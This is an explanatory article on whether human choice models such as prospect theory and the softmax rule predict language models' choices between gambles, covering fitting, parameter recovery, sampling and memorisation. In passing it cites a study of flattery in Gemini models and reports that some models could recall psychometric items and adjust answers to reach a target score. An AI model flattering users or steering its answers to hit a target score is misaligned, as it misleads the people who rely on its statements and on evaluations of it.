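# Whether cognitive models built for humans predict the choices of language models

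## What does it mean to apply a model of human choice to a language model?

A cognitive model is a mathematical model, with a few parameters, that turns a description of a task into predicted choices and sometimes predicted response times. Psychologists and economists built such models for people, who have limited time, attention and computing power. Well-known examples are prospect theory, which covers choices between gambles; the drift diffusion model, which covers the speed and accuracy of simple decisions; and resource-rational analysis, which explains errors as the result of using limited computation sensibly. Researchers have recently given the same tasks to large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and fitted the same equations to their answers. It is still unclear whether the equations predict those answers as well as they predict people's, and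 the answer depends on the task, the language model and what "predict" means.

Researchers apply models of human choice to language models partly for practical reasons. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that many leading developers don't release their training data or model weights, so outsiders often have only the models' behaviour to study. Psychologists have long worked under a similar restriction.

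### Bounded rationality

Models of limited human choice grew out of criticism of an older model, *homo economicus*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes this imagined agent as having complete information about its options, foreseeing all their consequences, and being able to solve any optimisation problem needed to find the best one. In the simplest version, it maximises expected value, which is the sum of an option's payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of £12, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of £6. Expected utility theory is more permissive because it replaces money with subjective value, or utility, so a second £1,000 may count for less than the first.

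In the 1950s the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon objected that no real organism can do the required calculations. In chess, one of his examples, a player would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe to play by exact calculation, but people still play, and some play well. Simon proposed studying the rational behaviour that is possible with the information and computing capacity agents actually have. He called this bounded rationality. One form of it is satisficing, in which the agent decides what level is good enough and takes the first option that reaches it.

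Simon wanted to know the procedure people use to decide. The economist Milton Friedman defended another tradition, in which researchers ask only whether people behave *as if* they were maximising something. A cognitive model can be meant to describe the procedure or only the behaviour, and sometimes the same equation can serve either purpose.

### The simplest cognitive model

A minimal model of choice has two parts. One part gives each option a value, V. The other turns values into probabilities of choosing, because people who face the same choice twice do not always choose alike. The usual rule for the second part is the softmax, which Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, use as their standard example. For two options it reads:

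P(A) = exp(β·V(A)) / [exp(β·V(A)) + exp(β·V(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[V(A) − V(B)]))

The probability of choosing each option depends on the two values only through their difference. The parameter β, called choice consistency, sets how reliably the option with the higher modelled value is chosen. At β = 0 both options are equally likely, and as β grows very large the choice stops being random.

Suppose the choice is between a sure £5 and a gamble with a 50% chance of £12. If value is equal to money, the gamble is worth 6 and the sure amount 5, a difference of 1. Suppose instead that value is money raised to a power σ, called the utility curvature. With σ = 0.5, each extra pound adds less value than the one before. The sure £5 is then worth √5, about 2.24, and the gamble is worth half of √12, about 1.73, so the preference switches to the sure £5.

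| β | Probability of the gamble, σ = 1 | Probability of the gamble, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 44% |
| 1 | 73% | 38% |
| 2 | 88% | 27% |
| 5 | 99% | 7% |

Fitting the model reverses this calculation. The researcher starts with the observed choices and searches for the β and σ that make them most probable, or that bring predicted choice rates closest to the observed ones. Prospect theory adds two parameters. Loss aversion (λ) is the factor by which a loss counts for more than an equal gain, and probability weighting (γ) measures how much stated probabilities are distorted in choice.

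β also has a trap in it. Its size depends on the units of value. If the same payoffs appear in pence and σ stays at 1, β must shrink a hundredfold to give the same predictions. A β from one study therefore means little next to a β from another unless both put payoffs on the same scale.

### How a language model produces a choice

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To obtain a choice, a researcher writes a prompt that describes two options, labels them A and B, and asks for a letter.

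An experimenter can calculate a language model's choice probabilities from its token probabilities or estimate them from repeated answers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) used prompts that end with the words "I choose Option", so that the next token is the choice. If the provider discloses the probabilities for that token, the experimenter can use them to calculate the choice probability. For example, if the model gives "A" a probability of 0.60 and "B" 0.20, with the rest spread over other tokens, then A's share of the valid answers is 75%. Otherwise, the experimenter can ask the same question many times and count the answers. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) queried each of 20 language models ten times with identical inputs, so the choice rates come in steps of a tenth when all ten answers are valid.

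Counting choices makes the results depend on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness the software allows when it draws a token. The step from a language model's internal scores to token probabilities is itself a softmax, with the scores divided by the temperature. For an answer one token long, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds of "A" against "B", and so doubles any β fitted to the choices, even though the scores have not changed. The fitted β therefore describes the network together with its sampling settings, whereas in people it describes the person. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, requested a temperature of 0.5 for all ten of their models, but two of OpenAI's accept only 1.0, and the service that relayed the requests did not report what it had applied.

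Language models also differ in how their developers trained them. A base model has learned only to continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model. Developers typically train it first on example answers, then on comparisons between better and worse answers, and often on problems whose solutions a program can check. A reasoning model has learned to write out intermediate steps before it answers, and the units of text in those steps are called reasoning tokens. A conversational model has gone through post-training but not through training for long reasoning, though a user can still ask it to think step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). In the choices that Ge and colleagues collected, reasoning models and conversational models formed two separate clusters, so it may be a mistake to make claims about how well a cognitive model fits language models as a whole.

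The kind of language model also affects how the experiment is run. Marks and Vollberg had to present the task to a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, as a text that breaks off mid-sentence. They took the first token of the continuation as the choice if it was A or B. Their post-trained models received instructions and could write up to 20,000 tokens. So a difference between the base model and the others could reflect the training, the format or the number of tokens available for calculation.

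### Own choice, role-play and prediction

A researcher can ask a language model about two gambles in at least three ways. The first is to ask it to choose one. The second is to ask it to choose in the role of a person, perhaps one with a stated age and income. The third is to ask it to predict what people would choose. The first gives the model's "own" choice, which means only that it was given nobody to imitate, not that it wants anything.

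A language model's own choices can differ from its predictions of human choices. A model might always choose the option with the higher expected value, but predict, based on text about human psychology in its training data, that most people prefer a sure gain to a gamble with a slightly higher expected value. Prospect theory with human parameter values would then fit the model's predictions but not its own choices. A researcher who pooled the two would report a moderate fit that is inaccurate for both.

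In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 9,831 gambling problems for which they had human answers. They asked the models which machine "the person" chooses, what percentage of a group chooses each machine, and "Which machine do you choose?" With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o's answers correlated with the higher-expected-value option at 0.94 when it predicted one person, 0.85 when it predicted percentages and 0.93 when it chose as "you". Human choices correlated with that option at 0.48. The form of the request therefore made little difference for GPT-4o, and all three kinds of answer followed expected value much more closely than people do. The correlations for the smaller Llama 3 8B varied more, at 0.57, 0.20 and 0.52. Both models date from 2024, and later ones may not show the same patterns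 across requests.

The line between simulating a human and eliciting the model's own choices is unclear. Liu and colleagues describe their "you" prompt as simulating a human participant, though its wording doesn't mention a human. Marks and Vollberg open with "You are a participant in a decision-making study" and explicitly treat the answers as the model's own rather than as guesses about a user. Ge and colleagues assign no role and present two options. The papers' labels put the first two prompts in different categories, although the second's wording is, if anything, more suggestive of a human.

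The goal stated in the prompt also affects a model's choices. All of Liu and colleagues' prompts say that the chooser aims to maximise the dollars received, which nearly dictates the expected-value answer, whereas Marks and Vollberg ask for the option the model "would prefer". Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models a large set of experiments designed to document human biases and found that prompting for rational decisions reduced the biases. The goal stated in Liu and colleagues' prompts may therefore explain some of the near-perfect rationality in their data.

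*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) gave language models the same short stories in several framings. In one, a user has tasted a friend's cake, has a private opinion of it, and asks what to say. The answer is advice to someone else, and a language model could advise tact where it would itself be blunt.

The choice among these requests depends on what researchers want to claim. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) makes this point about whether a language model needs to resemble humans at all. To replace survey respondents, a language model has to resemble them. To forecast what a trading agent will do with an account, researchers need data on the agent's own choices, which may or may not turn out to resemble people's.

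### Three senses of transfer

Transfer means that a model built for people also predicts language models. The word covers three claims of unequal strength.

The equations of a human choice model may fit a language model once a researcher re-estimates the parameters from the language model's choices. The parameter values estimated from people may also transfer, so that they predict the language model's choices without refitting. Marks and Vollberg found that versions of prospect theory best fitted the choices of eight of their nine post-trained language models, but with parameter values unlike those of people. Their estimates of λ, the loss-aversion parameter, lay between 0.88 and 1.59, mostly close to the neutral value of 1, while the classic human estimate is 2.25. Using the human value would have predicted far more caution about losses than the language models showed. *Large Language Models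 are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) likewise fitted a single choice model to people and to several language models and found significantly different parameter values, with some of the language models choosing much more consistently than people.

Sometimes even the equations look wrong for a language model. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither expected utility theory nor a later version of prospect theory reproduced the pattern of Gemma 2 9B's preferences over three-outcome gambles. But the paper used fixed parameter values for its prospect-theory predictions, so the mismatch is clearer evidence against those values than against the equations.

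The strongest claim is that the mechanism transfers, meaning that the language model arrives at its choice by the steps the theory ascribes to people. Ku and colleagues use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. The claim here is about the procedure. Predicting choices well does not establish it, because different procedures can produce the same choices. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested a theory in which context changes human choices by changing how people categorise a problem and which features they attend to. Across 12 language models and 140,000 trials of product choice, context shifted choices and categories much as in people, but it did not reliably shift the weight between features such as price and quality, which is part of the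 proposed mechanism.

Models of human choice might also predict the choices of language models, because language models learn from an enormous record of human decisions and of what people say about them. But this is uncertain, because language models run on different hardware and don't share human limits of memory and attention. Developers also train them to predict text and then to satisfy users or solve problems, and none of these is the task that shaped human choice. The training goal can affect behavior in odd ways. In an experiment that Ku and colleagues describe, GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in text.

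### Behavioural specifications

If a cognitive model fits, it can serve as a behavioural specification as well as a summary of an experiment. A behavioural specification is a statement of what a system will choose (descriptive) or ought to choose (normative) in a stated class of situations, and it must be precise enough to be checked.

A descriptive specification might be that, when offered two gambles with stated probabilities and payoffs up to £20, in a given prompt format and at temperature 1, this language model follows the softmax rule with σ = 1, β = 2 and no distortion of probabilities. In the example above, the model should then choose the gamble over the sure £5 in about 88 of 100 runs. A count of 85 would be well within chance, but a count of 60 would refute the specification. The claim that "the model is fairly rational" is too vague to be refuted this way. The stated class of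 situations also has to include the exact system, which can be hard to identify. Marks and Vollberg warn that the service they used may direct the same model name to different versions of the software over time.

A normative specification might require the system to take the option with the higher expected value at least 99 times in 100 whenever the gap is £1 or more. The language model just described would satisfy its descriptive specification perfectly but violate this one. Running the system shows whether it meets the norm, but somebody has to choose the norm first, and expected value is not the obvious choice for every purpose. Marks and Vollberg note that an agent that maximises expected value will take risks that a loss-averse user finds unacceptable, while an agent that follows the user's preferences gives up expected return.

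## How can one tell whether such a model fits?

A cognitive model gives probabilities, while an agent makes definite choices, so a single choice rarely shows that the model is right or wrong. Researchers therefore ask how probable the model made the whole set of observed choices. That probability is the likelihood. It is a product of many numbers below 1, so they usually work with its logarithm, the log-likelihood:

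LL = Σ log P(cₜ)

Here cₜ is the choice on trial t and P(cₜ) is the probability the model gave it. A model that gave every observed choice a probability of 1 would score zero, and lower probabilities make the score more negative.

A search for the parameter values with the highest log-likelihood can settle on values that fit better than nearby values but are not the best overall. This can happen because the fitting problem is not convex for a common class of learning models, as Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*. Wilson and Collins recommend repeating the search from many random starting points and keeping the best result.

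### Penalties, held-out choices and two other scores

Suppose a language model faces the earlier choice between a sure £5 and a 50% chance of £12, and takes the gamble in 8 of 10 runs. The table compares four models of this behaviour. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) equals −2·LL + k·log(T), where k is the number of fitted parameters and T is the number of choices. A lower BIC is better.

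| Model | k | LL | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | −6.93 | 13.86 |
| The agent's own choice frequency (80%) | 1 | −5.00 | 12.31 |
| Expected value, with β fitted | 1 | −5.00 | 12.31 |
| Curved utility, with β and σ fitted | 2 | −5.00 | 14.61 |

The expected-value model fits best at β = 1.39, where it predicts that the gamble is chosen 80% of the time. Adding σ doesn't improve the fit, because one choice rate can't determine two parameters, and the penalty for the extra parameter makes the larger model score worse than random choice. The expected-value model also ties with a model that ignores the amounts of money and just repeats the observed frequency. Only gambles with different values can distinguish these two models.

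BIC penalizes extra parameters because they can fit noise in the data. Wilson and Collins give the extreme case of a model with one parameter per choice, which fits perfectly and predicts nothing. Held-out prediction tests for this directly by scoring the fitted model on choices that were not used to fit it. With language models, it matters which choices the researcher holds out. If the researcher runs the same prompt ten times and splits the runs at random, the same gamble appears in both the fitting data and the test data, and the test mostly shows that the language model repeats itself. Predicting choices between new gambles is a harder test. Ge and colleagues scored their models on held-out data, but all the gambles in their study are variations on three base pairs, so the test covers a narrow range.

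They also used two scores that compare predicted with observed choice rates. Mean squared error averages the squared gaps between them, and correlation measures whether they rise and fall together across conditions. A model can do well on one score and poorly on the other. When the gambles appeared as lists of past outcomes, a version of prospect theory predicted Gemini 2.5 Pro's choice rates with an error of 0.025 and a correlation of 0.94. For the smaller Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the error was lower, at 0.020, but the correlation was only 0.44. This can happen when an agent's choice rates stay close to their average, because a model that predicts roughly that average every time then has a small error even if it doesn't capture how the rates vary. Correlation doesn't detect constant errors, so a model that predicts every rate 20 percentage points too high still has a perfect correlation.

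### What a cognitive model has to beat

Predicting choices better than chance is weak evidence that a model fits, because a rule that always predicts the agent's most frequent choice can also do much better than chance. In Marks and Vollberg's gambling study, Llama 4 Maverick took the gamble on 32% of trials when it had the higher expected value and on 23% when it had the lower. A rule that always predicts the sure option would be right on 68% of the first group and 77% of the second. An accuracy of 73%, the lowest they report for their fits, could therefore mean very little. They also report McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's log-likelihood to that of a baseline that uses only the agent's overall choice frequency. It is zero for a model that does no better than this baseline. Their best fits reached 0.81, but no model fitted Llama 4 Maverick well.

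For many recent language models, plain expected value is the baseline that explains choices best. GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and two others took the gamble on at least 94% of the trials where its expected value was higher than the sure option's, and on at most 10% of those where it was lower. Prospect theory still beat expected value, partly because most of the language models preferred the sure option when the two were worth the same. I would be cautious about this result, because expected value plus a constant preference for the sure option might explain those ties just as well, and the comparison of five models did not include it.

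### Recovering parameters and simulating choices

Parameter recovery is the first check needed before interpreting the parameters of a model that scores well. The researcher picks parameter values, uses the model to simulate choices in the same experiment, fits the model to those choices and compares the estimates with the original values. Weak agreement means the experiment can't measure the parameter, even for an agent that follows the model exactly.

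How well a fit recovers parameters depends on their true values. In Wilson and Collins's example, a learning task with 1,000 trials, recovery worked best for β between 1 and 10. *The Importance of Constraint Smoothness for Parameter Estimation in Computational Cognitive Modeling* (2018) also reports that raising β above about 10 changes choices little in practice. Both figures apply to tasks with rewards of about 0 to 1. An experiment that recovers human parameters well may therefore fail to recover those of a language model that chooses far more consistently. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) accordingly ran the recovery check separately for each agent, with 15 refits.

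Having the best BIC does not guarantee that a model's parameters can be recovered accurately. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of how people learn what others value, the correlation between true and recovered parameters fell from 0.97 for a one-parameter model to 0.44 for a nine-parameter one. The model with the best BIC had seven parameters and a correlation of only 0.63.

Poor recovery often comes from a lack of identifiability, which means that the data determine only a combination of parameters, not each one separately. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) analyses agents that must judge probabilities themselves. Their choices depend on β multiplied by the difference in expected utility, which in turn depends on both their beliefs and their utilities. In simulations, the method estimated β precisely, but a change in the estimated beliefs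 could be offset by a change in the estimated utilities. Adding gambles with stated probabilities makes the utilities identifiable in principle, but at a realistic sample size it reduced the uncertainty about them by less than 1%. Helzner also applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, at different sampling temperatures. The data supported a systematic effect of temperature on β in two of the four combinations of model and task.

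Parameter recovery assumes that the cognitive model is true, so it can't show whether it is. To test the model, the researcher simulates choices from the fitted version and checks whether they show the same patterns as the real data. Wilson and Collins describe a case in which a model that merely repeats earlier choices outscored a rival on every measure of fit. In simulation, it could not switch when the better option became the worse one, although the agent that produced the data did. Researchers need both checks to trust a fitted parameter, because recovery can succeed for a false model and many different parameter values can produce a realistic simulation.

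### The near-deterministic chooser

Suppose an agent can accept or refuse three gambles. Each offers a 50% chance of winning 10 and otherwise a loss, of 5, 8 or 12. The agent always accepts the first two and always refuses the third. If value is proportional to money and the agent doesn't distort probabilities, a gamble with a possible loss of L is worth

V = 0.5·10 − 0.5·λ·L = 5 − λL/2

Refusing is worth zero, so the agent should accept whenever λ is below 10/L. Accepting the loss of 8 requires λ < 1.25, and refusing the loss of 12 requires λ > 0.83. Every value in between reproduces all three choices. At β = 100, the model gives the observed choices a probability above 99.99% whether λ is 0.9 (the agent favours gains), 1.0 (it treats gains and losses alike) or 1.2 (it is averse to losses). If σ is also free, the range can widen. At σ = 2, it runs from 0.69 to 1.56.

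A noisier agent would reveal more. Suppose it accepts the three gambles 90%, 65% and 17% of the time. Under the softmax, the log-odds of accepting are β·(5 − λL/2), a straight line in L. Two of the rates give β ≈ 1 and λ ≈ 1.1, and the third tests the result. With a perfectly consistent agent, the researcher has to offer gambles closer to the switching point. Accepting a loss of 9 and refusing one of 11 would narrow λ to between 0.91 and 1.11. Refusing a loss of exactly 10 would suggest that λ is above 1, but an agent that maximises expected value and declines when indifferent would do the same.

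Not knowing λ reduces predictive accuracy only to a limited extent. Agents with λ = 0.9 and λ = 1.2 choose differently only when the loss is between roughly 8.3 and 11.1. So a fitted model can predict most choices correctly even if its parameter is almost no guide to how the agent treats losses.

Real language models produce this problem regularly. For gambles with stated probabilities, Ge and colleagues' fits for GPT-5.1 and Olmo-3-32B-Think both had correlations that round to 1.00. The estimated σ was 0.87 for GPT-5.1 and 1.33 for Olmo, which taken literally means that extra money loses value for one and gains value for the other. But both fits had β estimates at the upper limit of 1,000, so the difference may reflect little more than where the search stopped. Ge and colleagues themselves advise against treating the parameters as precise. (Loss aversion and choice consistency can also be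 confused with each other when all the outcomes are losses.)

Marks and Vollberg don't interpret λ if the fitted model predicts at least 98% of choices. Only one condition in their stock-trading study passed this screen. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, fitted a learning model to DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 with β capped at 5. Most group estimates came out above 4.99. Wang and colleagues interpret these estimates as genuine determinism, but the cap determined their value, and when the options were equally rewarding, the run-by-run estimates of β had a reliability near zero.

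### What counts as a participant

Wang and colleagues ran each language model 200 times per condition and called the runs simulated participants. All 200 runs of GPT-4.1 share one network, unlike the 200 different people in a human experiment, whose spread indicates how the result might vary in the population. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that such runs may be independent draws from one model's output distribution, but that treating them as independent people makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

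A standard formula from survey statistics, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, gives the size of the error. If answers come in clusters of average size n, and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same cluster, the design effect is 1 + ρ(n − 1). The effective sample size is the number of answers divided by the design effect. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Gemini models, had 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. With ρ = 0.171, the design effect was 5.15, so the responses carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, and the reported intervals should have been about 2.3 times as wide.

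The right unit depends on the claim. To describe one language model, a researcher needs many gambles and prompts, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends planning the sample size around distinct prompts. Marks and Vollberg's 30 simulated participants per condition differ in the gambles they saw, the trial order and the random variation in their answers. The intervals cover these sources of variation for one model under one set of prompts, and Marks and Vollberg state that they don't extend to other models or versions.

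Testing a claim about language models in general requires many models, and related models aren't independent samples. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 models, some of which were retrained versions of others, and used a multilevel regression that groups related models. *GYROval* warns that tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% can have a true rate of 8% to 12% when they include only 11 to 20 models.

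### Token probabilities and sampled answers

Repeated runs also measure choice rates imprecisely. If a language model's true rate is 50%, ten runs give an estimate with a standard error of 16 percentage points. Token probabilities are another way to measure the rate. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, proved that the two measures agree on average if the software samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities (temperature 1, with no tokens excluded). When they had a language model simulate shoppers facing different prices, token probabilities needed up to 20 times less computation than repeated runs to give a sufficiently accurate estimate.

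The gain depends on what the language model writes before it answers. Let b be the probability of "A" at the moment of choice in one run. The variance of a sampled choice is then

Var(choice) = Var(b) + E[b(1 − b)]

and using b in place of the sampled answer removes the second term. If the answer is the first token, b is the same in every run and one query is enough. A reasoning model may write several paragraphs and conclude that A is better, after which b is close to 1. In another run it may conclude the opposite. The second term is then almost zero, so token probabilities save almost nothing, and a researcher who took b from a single run would mistake a divided chooser for a certain one.

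### Order, wording and memorised experiments

Option order and wording can also affect choices, more in some kinds of language model than in others. If a model always answers "A" and the researcher puts each gamble first in half the trials, every gamble is chosen 50% of the time and the fitted β is zero. The model then looks random, although its answers are perfectly predictable. Balancing the order stops the bias from favouring one gamble but leaves it in the data. Wilson and Collins found in simulations that adding a parameter for side bias greatly improved the recovery of the other parameters. Similarly, researchers should phrase each problem in several ways and separately measure how much the answers vary between phrasings.

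Memorisation is harder to rule out. Famous gambles and the choices people made between them appear in textbooks and papers that may be in the training data. A language model could therefore reproduce the published human answer without valuing the options in the way prospect theory describes. There is direct evidence that models have such knowledge of psychological questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that at least some of the 21 models it tested could recall items, knew the scoring rules and could adjust their answers to reach a target score.

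Ge and colleagues wrote gambles that resemble the classic ones without copying them, and Coda-Forno and colleagues chose experiments that a program can generate afresh. New wording and numbers help against verbatim recall, but *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) argues that only genuinely new material can expose more diffuse memorisation. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) changed the payoffs of known games so that the familiar human result was no longer advantageous. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other normally gets nothing by rejecting it. In the altered version, the second player receives 40 points for rejecting, so refusing an offer of 37 earns more than accepting it. The same language model played both roles and might never have made such an offer, so the experimenters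 also presented a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points, with twenty games at each.

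## Does prospect theory predict choices between stated gambles?

Prospect theory is the best-known model of how people choose between gambles with stated payoffs and probabilities. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979 and revised it in 1992. They wanted to explain why people's choices regularly depart from expected utility theory. For example, people are reluctant to accept a coin toss that could win them slightly more than it could lose them.

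### The formulas

In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as changes from a reference point, usually what they have now, rather than as amounts of final wealth. Someone who expected a £1,000 bonus and gets £600 may experience the difference as a £400 loss. Experiments with gambles usually set the reference point at zero, so every win is a gain and every payment is a loss.

A value function turns each change x into subjective value:

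v(x) = x^σ for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ·(−x)^σ for losses (x < 0)

When the utility curvature σ is below 1, each extra pound gained or lost matters less than the one before, which makes people cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses. With σ = 0.5, people prefer a sure £5 to a 50% chance of £10, but they prefer a 50% chance of losing £10 to a sure loss of £5. The loss-aversion parameter λ multiplies the value of every loss.

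People also distort probabilities. The usual formula for the weight of a probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

At γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. At γ = 0.7, a 10% chance gets a weight of 17%, a 50% chance gets 46%, and a 90% chance gets 78%, so rare outcomes get more weight than their probability and likely ones get less.

A gamble that wins x with probability p and otherwise loses y has the value

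V = w(p)·v(x) + w(1 − p)·v(−y)

If both outcomes are gains or both are losses, the formula treats the one nearer zero as certain and weights only the difference in value: V = v(y) + w(p)·[v(x) − v(y)]. The softmax rule then turns values into choice probabilities and adds a fourth parameter, choice consistency (β). For people, the classic estimates from the 1992 revision are λ ≈ 2.25 and σ ≈ 0.88, and *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses them as its human benchmark.

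### A worked gamble

Suppose an agent can accept or refuse a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 9. If value is linear (σ = 1) and the agent doesn't distort probabilities, the toss is worth

V = 0.5·10 − 0.5·λ·9 = 5 − 4.5λ

Refusing is worth zero, so the agent is indifferent at λ = 10/9, or about 1.11. The table shows how often it accepts at β = 1.

| λ | Value of the toss | Probability of accepting |
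|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 1.04 | 74% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 1.05 | 0.28 | 57% |
| 1.19 | −0.36 | 41% |
| 1.96 | −3.82 | 2% |
| 2.25 | −5.13 | 0.6% |

An agent with λ = 1.05 therefore accepts more often than not, while one with the classic human value almost never does. But the gap depends on β. At β = 0.1, the first agent accepts 51% of the time and the second 37%.

A simple way to estimate λ is to keep the gain fixed and raise the loss until the agent refuses. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) does this with a gain of $6. An agent that accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5 must have a λ between 6/5 and 6/4, and the estimate is the midpoint, 1.35. (The same paper varies whether the prompt first describes an experiment on loss aversion or one on gain seeking.)

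### Why losses alone cannot reveal loss aversion

Loss aversion is about how losses compare with gains, so measuring it requires gambles that contain both. If every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies the value of both options. Let D(A) be the weighted size of option A's losses before that multiplication, so that V(A) = −λ·D(A). The softmax rule becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[V(A) − V(B)])) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·λ·[D(B) − D(A)]))

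When both options are losses, choice sensitivity (β) and loss aversion (λ) affect the choice only through their product. Suppose an agent chooses between a sure loss of 5 and a 50% chance of losing 12. If value is linear and the 50% chance has a weight of 0.5, the weighted losses are 5 and 6, and the probability of taking the sure loss is 1 / (1 + exp(−β·λ)). This probability is 88% for an agent with β = 2 and λ = 1, one with β = 1 and λ = 2, or one with β = 0.5 and λ = 4.

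Adding gambles that contain only gains doesn't really help. They determine β, and dividing β·λ by β gives a λ that only measures how consistently the agent chooses among losses compared with gains. An agent that answers questions about losses more erratically than questions about gains would appear to care less about losing, although it has never weighed a loss against a gain.

Ge and colleagues used only gambles with all gains or all losses, and fitting the standard equations gave unreliable estimates of λ. For choices between stated gambles, the estimate was 0.01 for GPT-4.1, 66 for their human participants, and 1,000, the highest value allowed, for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Ge and colleagues therefore prefer a version with one β for gains and another for losses, and their comparison of 20 models doesn't rely on λ.

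### Good fits with little loss aversion

Researchers have fitted these equations to language models since at least 2024, when Jia and colleagues estimated prospect-theory parameters from the models' choices, and Ross, Kim and Lo used utility theory to map the models' biases. Ge and colleagues say the accounts in this literature conflict. Both 2024 studies came before reasoning models were common, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

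Marks and Vollberg collected more recent data in June 2026. Each simulated participant made 90 choices between a 50:50 gamble and a sure option, with amounts from £0.20 to £12. A third of the gambles mixed gains and losses, a third had only gains and a third had only losses. The nine post-trained models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5.

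Some version of prospect theory was the best fit for eight of the nine language models, but loss aversion did little to improve the fit for several of them. Marks and Vollberg use "expected utility" to mean a curve that bends separately for gains and losses around zero. This is prospect theory with the loss-aversion parameter, λ, fixed at 1, so comparing it with the model that lets λ vary shows how much λ improves the fit. The table gives BIC scores for five of the language models, and lower is better.

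| Language model | Expected value | With σ | With σ and λ | With λ and separate σ for gains and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 1,890 | 1,335 | 1,273 | 1,280 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2,055 | 1,352 | 1,292 | 1,298 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,560 | 1,250 | 1,134 | 1,095 |
| GPT-5 nano | 879 | 886 | 872 | 736 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3,527 | 3,370 | 2,709 | 2,681 |

For Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5, curvature alone produces about nine tenths of the improvement over expected value. GPT-4o mini is the only one of the five models for which λ makes the largest difference. Its estimated λ is 0.88, so it gives gains slightly more weight than losses.

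Eight of the nine estimates of λ lie between 0.88 and 1.19. The ninth, 1.59, is for Llama 4 Maverick, whose choices none of the money-based models fitted well. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found λ ≈ 1 for the "thinking" versions of Qwen3 on 50:50 gambles that mix gains and losses. A 2024 meta-analysis by Brown, Imai and colleagues estimated λ at 1.96 for humans.

Even the estimates of λ above 1 can overstate loss aversion, because they come from the version with separate exponents for gains and losses, where λ gives the relative weight of losses and gains only at £1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had λ = 1.19, with exponents of 0.97 for gains and 0.91 for losses, so a loss of £10 counts 1.19·10^0.91 / 10^0.97, or about 1.04, times as much as a gain of £10. If value were linear, a model with a λ of 1.19 would refuse the coin toss in the worked example more often than not, but with Claude's fitted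 exponents the toss is slightly favourable if the amounts are in pounds.

The way models handle ties may explain much of the remaining loss aversion. Eight of the nine models took the sure option on 62% to 89% of trials where both options had the same expected value. In the stock-trading version of the task, four of the six combinations of model and condition produced no purchases of a stock whose possible gain equalled its possible loss. Any λ slightly above 1 reproduces that pattern. In three of those four cases, adding σ and λ improved the fit, lowering the BIC from 263 to 44, but the estimate of λ reflects little more than which way the model breaks ties.

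Marks and Vollberg didn't test the simpler explanation of a fixed preference for the sure option. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) tested something close to it by adding terms to prospect theory for a tendency to take or avoid gambles regardless of the amounts. That version performed better than both expected value and ordinary prospect theory. Marks and Vollberg's comparison also can't test probability weighting, because all their gambles are 50:50 and they don't fit the weighting parameter, γ.

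The result also depends on how the gambles are presented. Marks and Vollberg tested two of the models in additional conditions. When they gave GPT-5 nano all the gambles in one list, a plain expected-value model had the best BIC. In the same condition, Kimi K2.5's loss-aversion parameter λ rose from 1.07 to 1.28.

### Do ratings of feelings reveal the value function?

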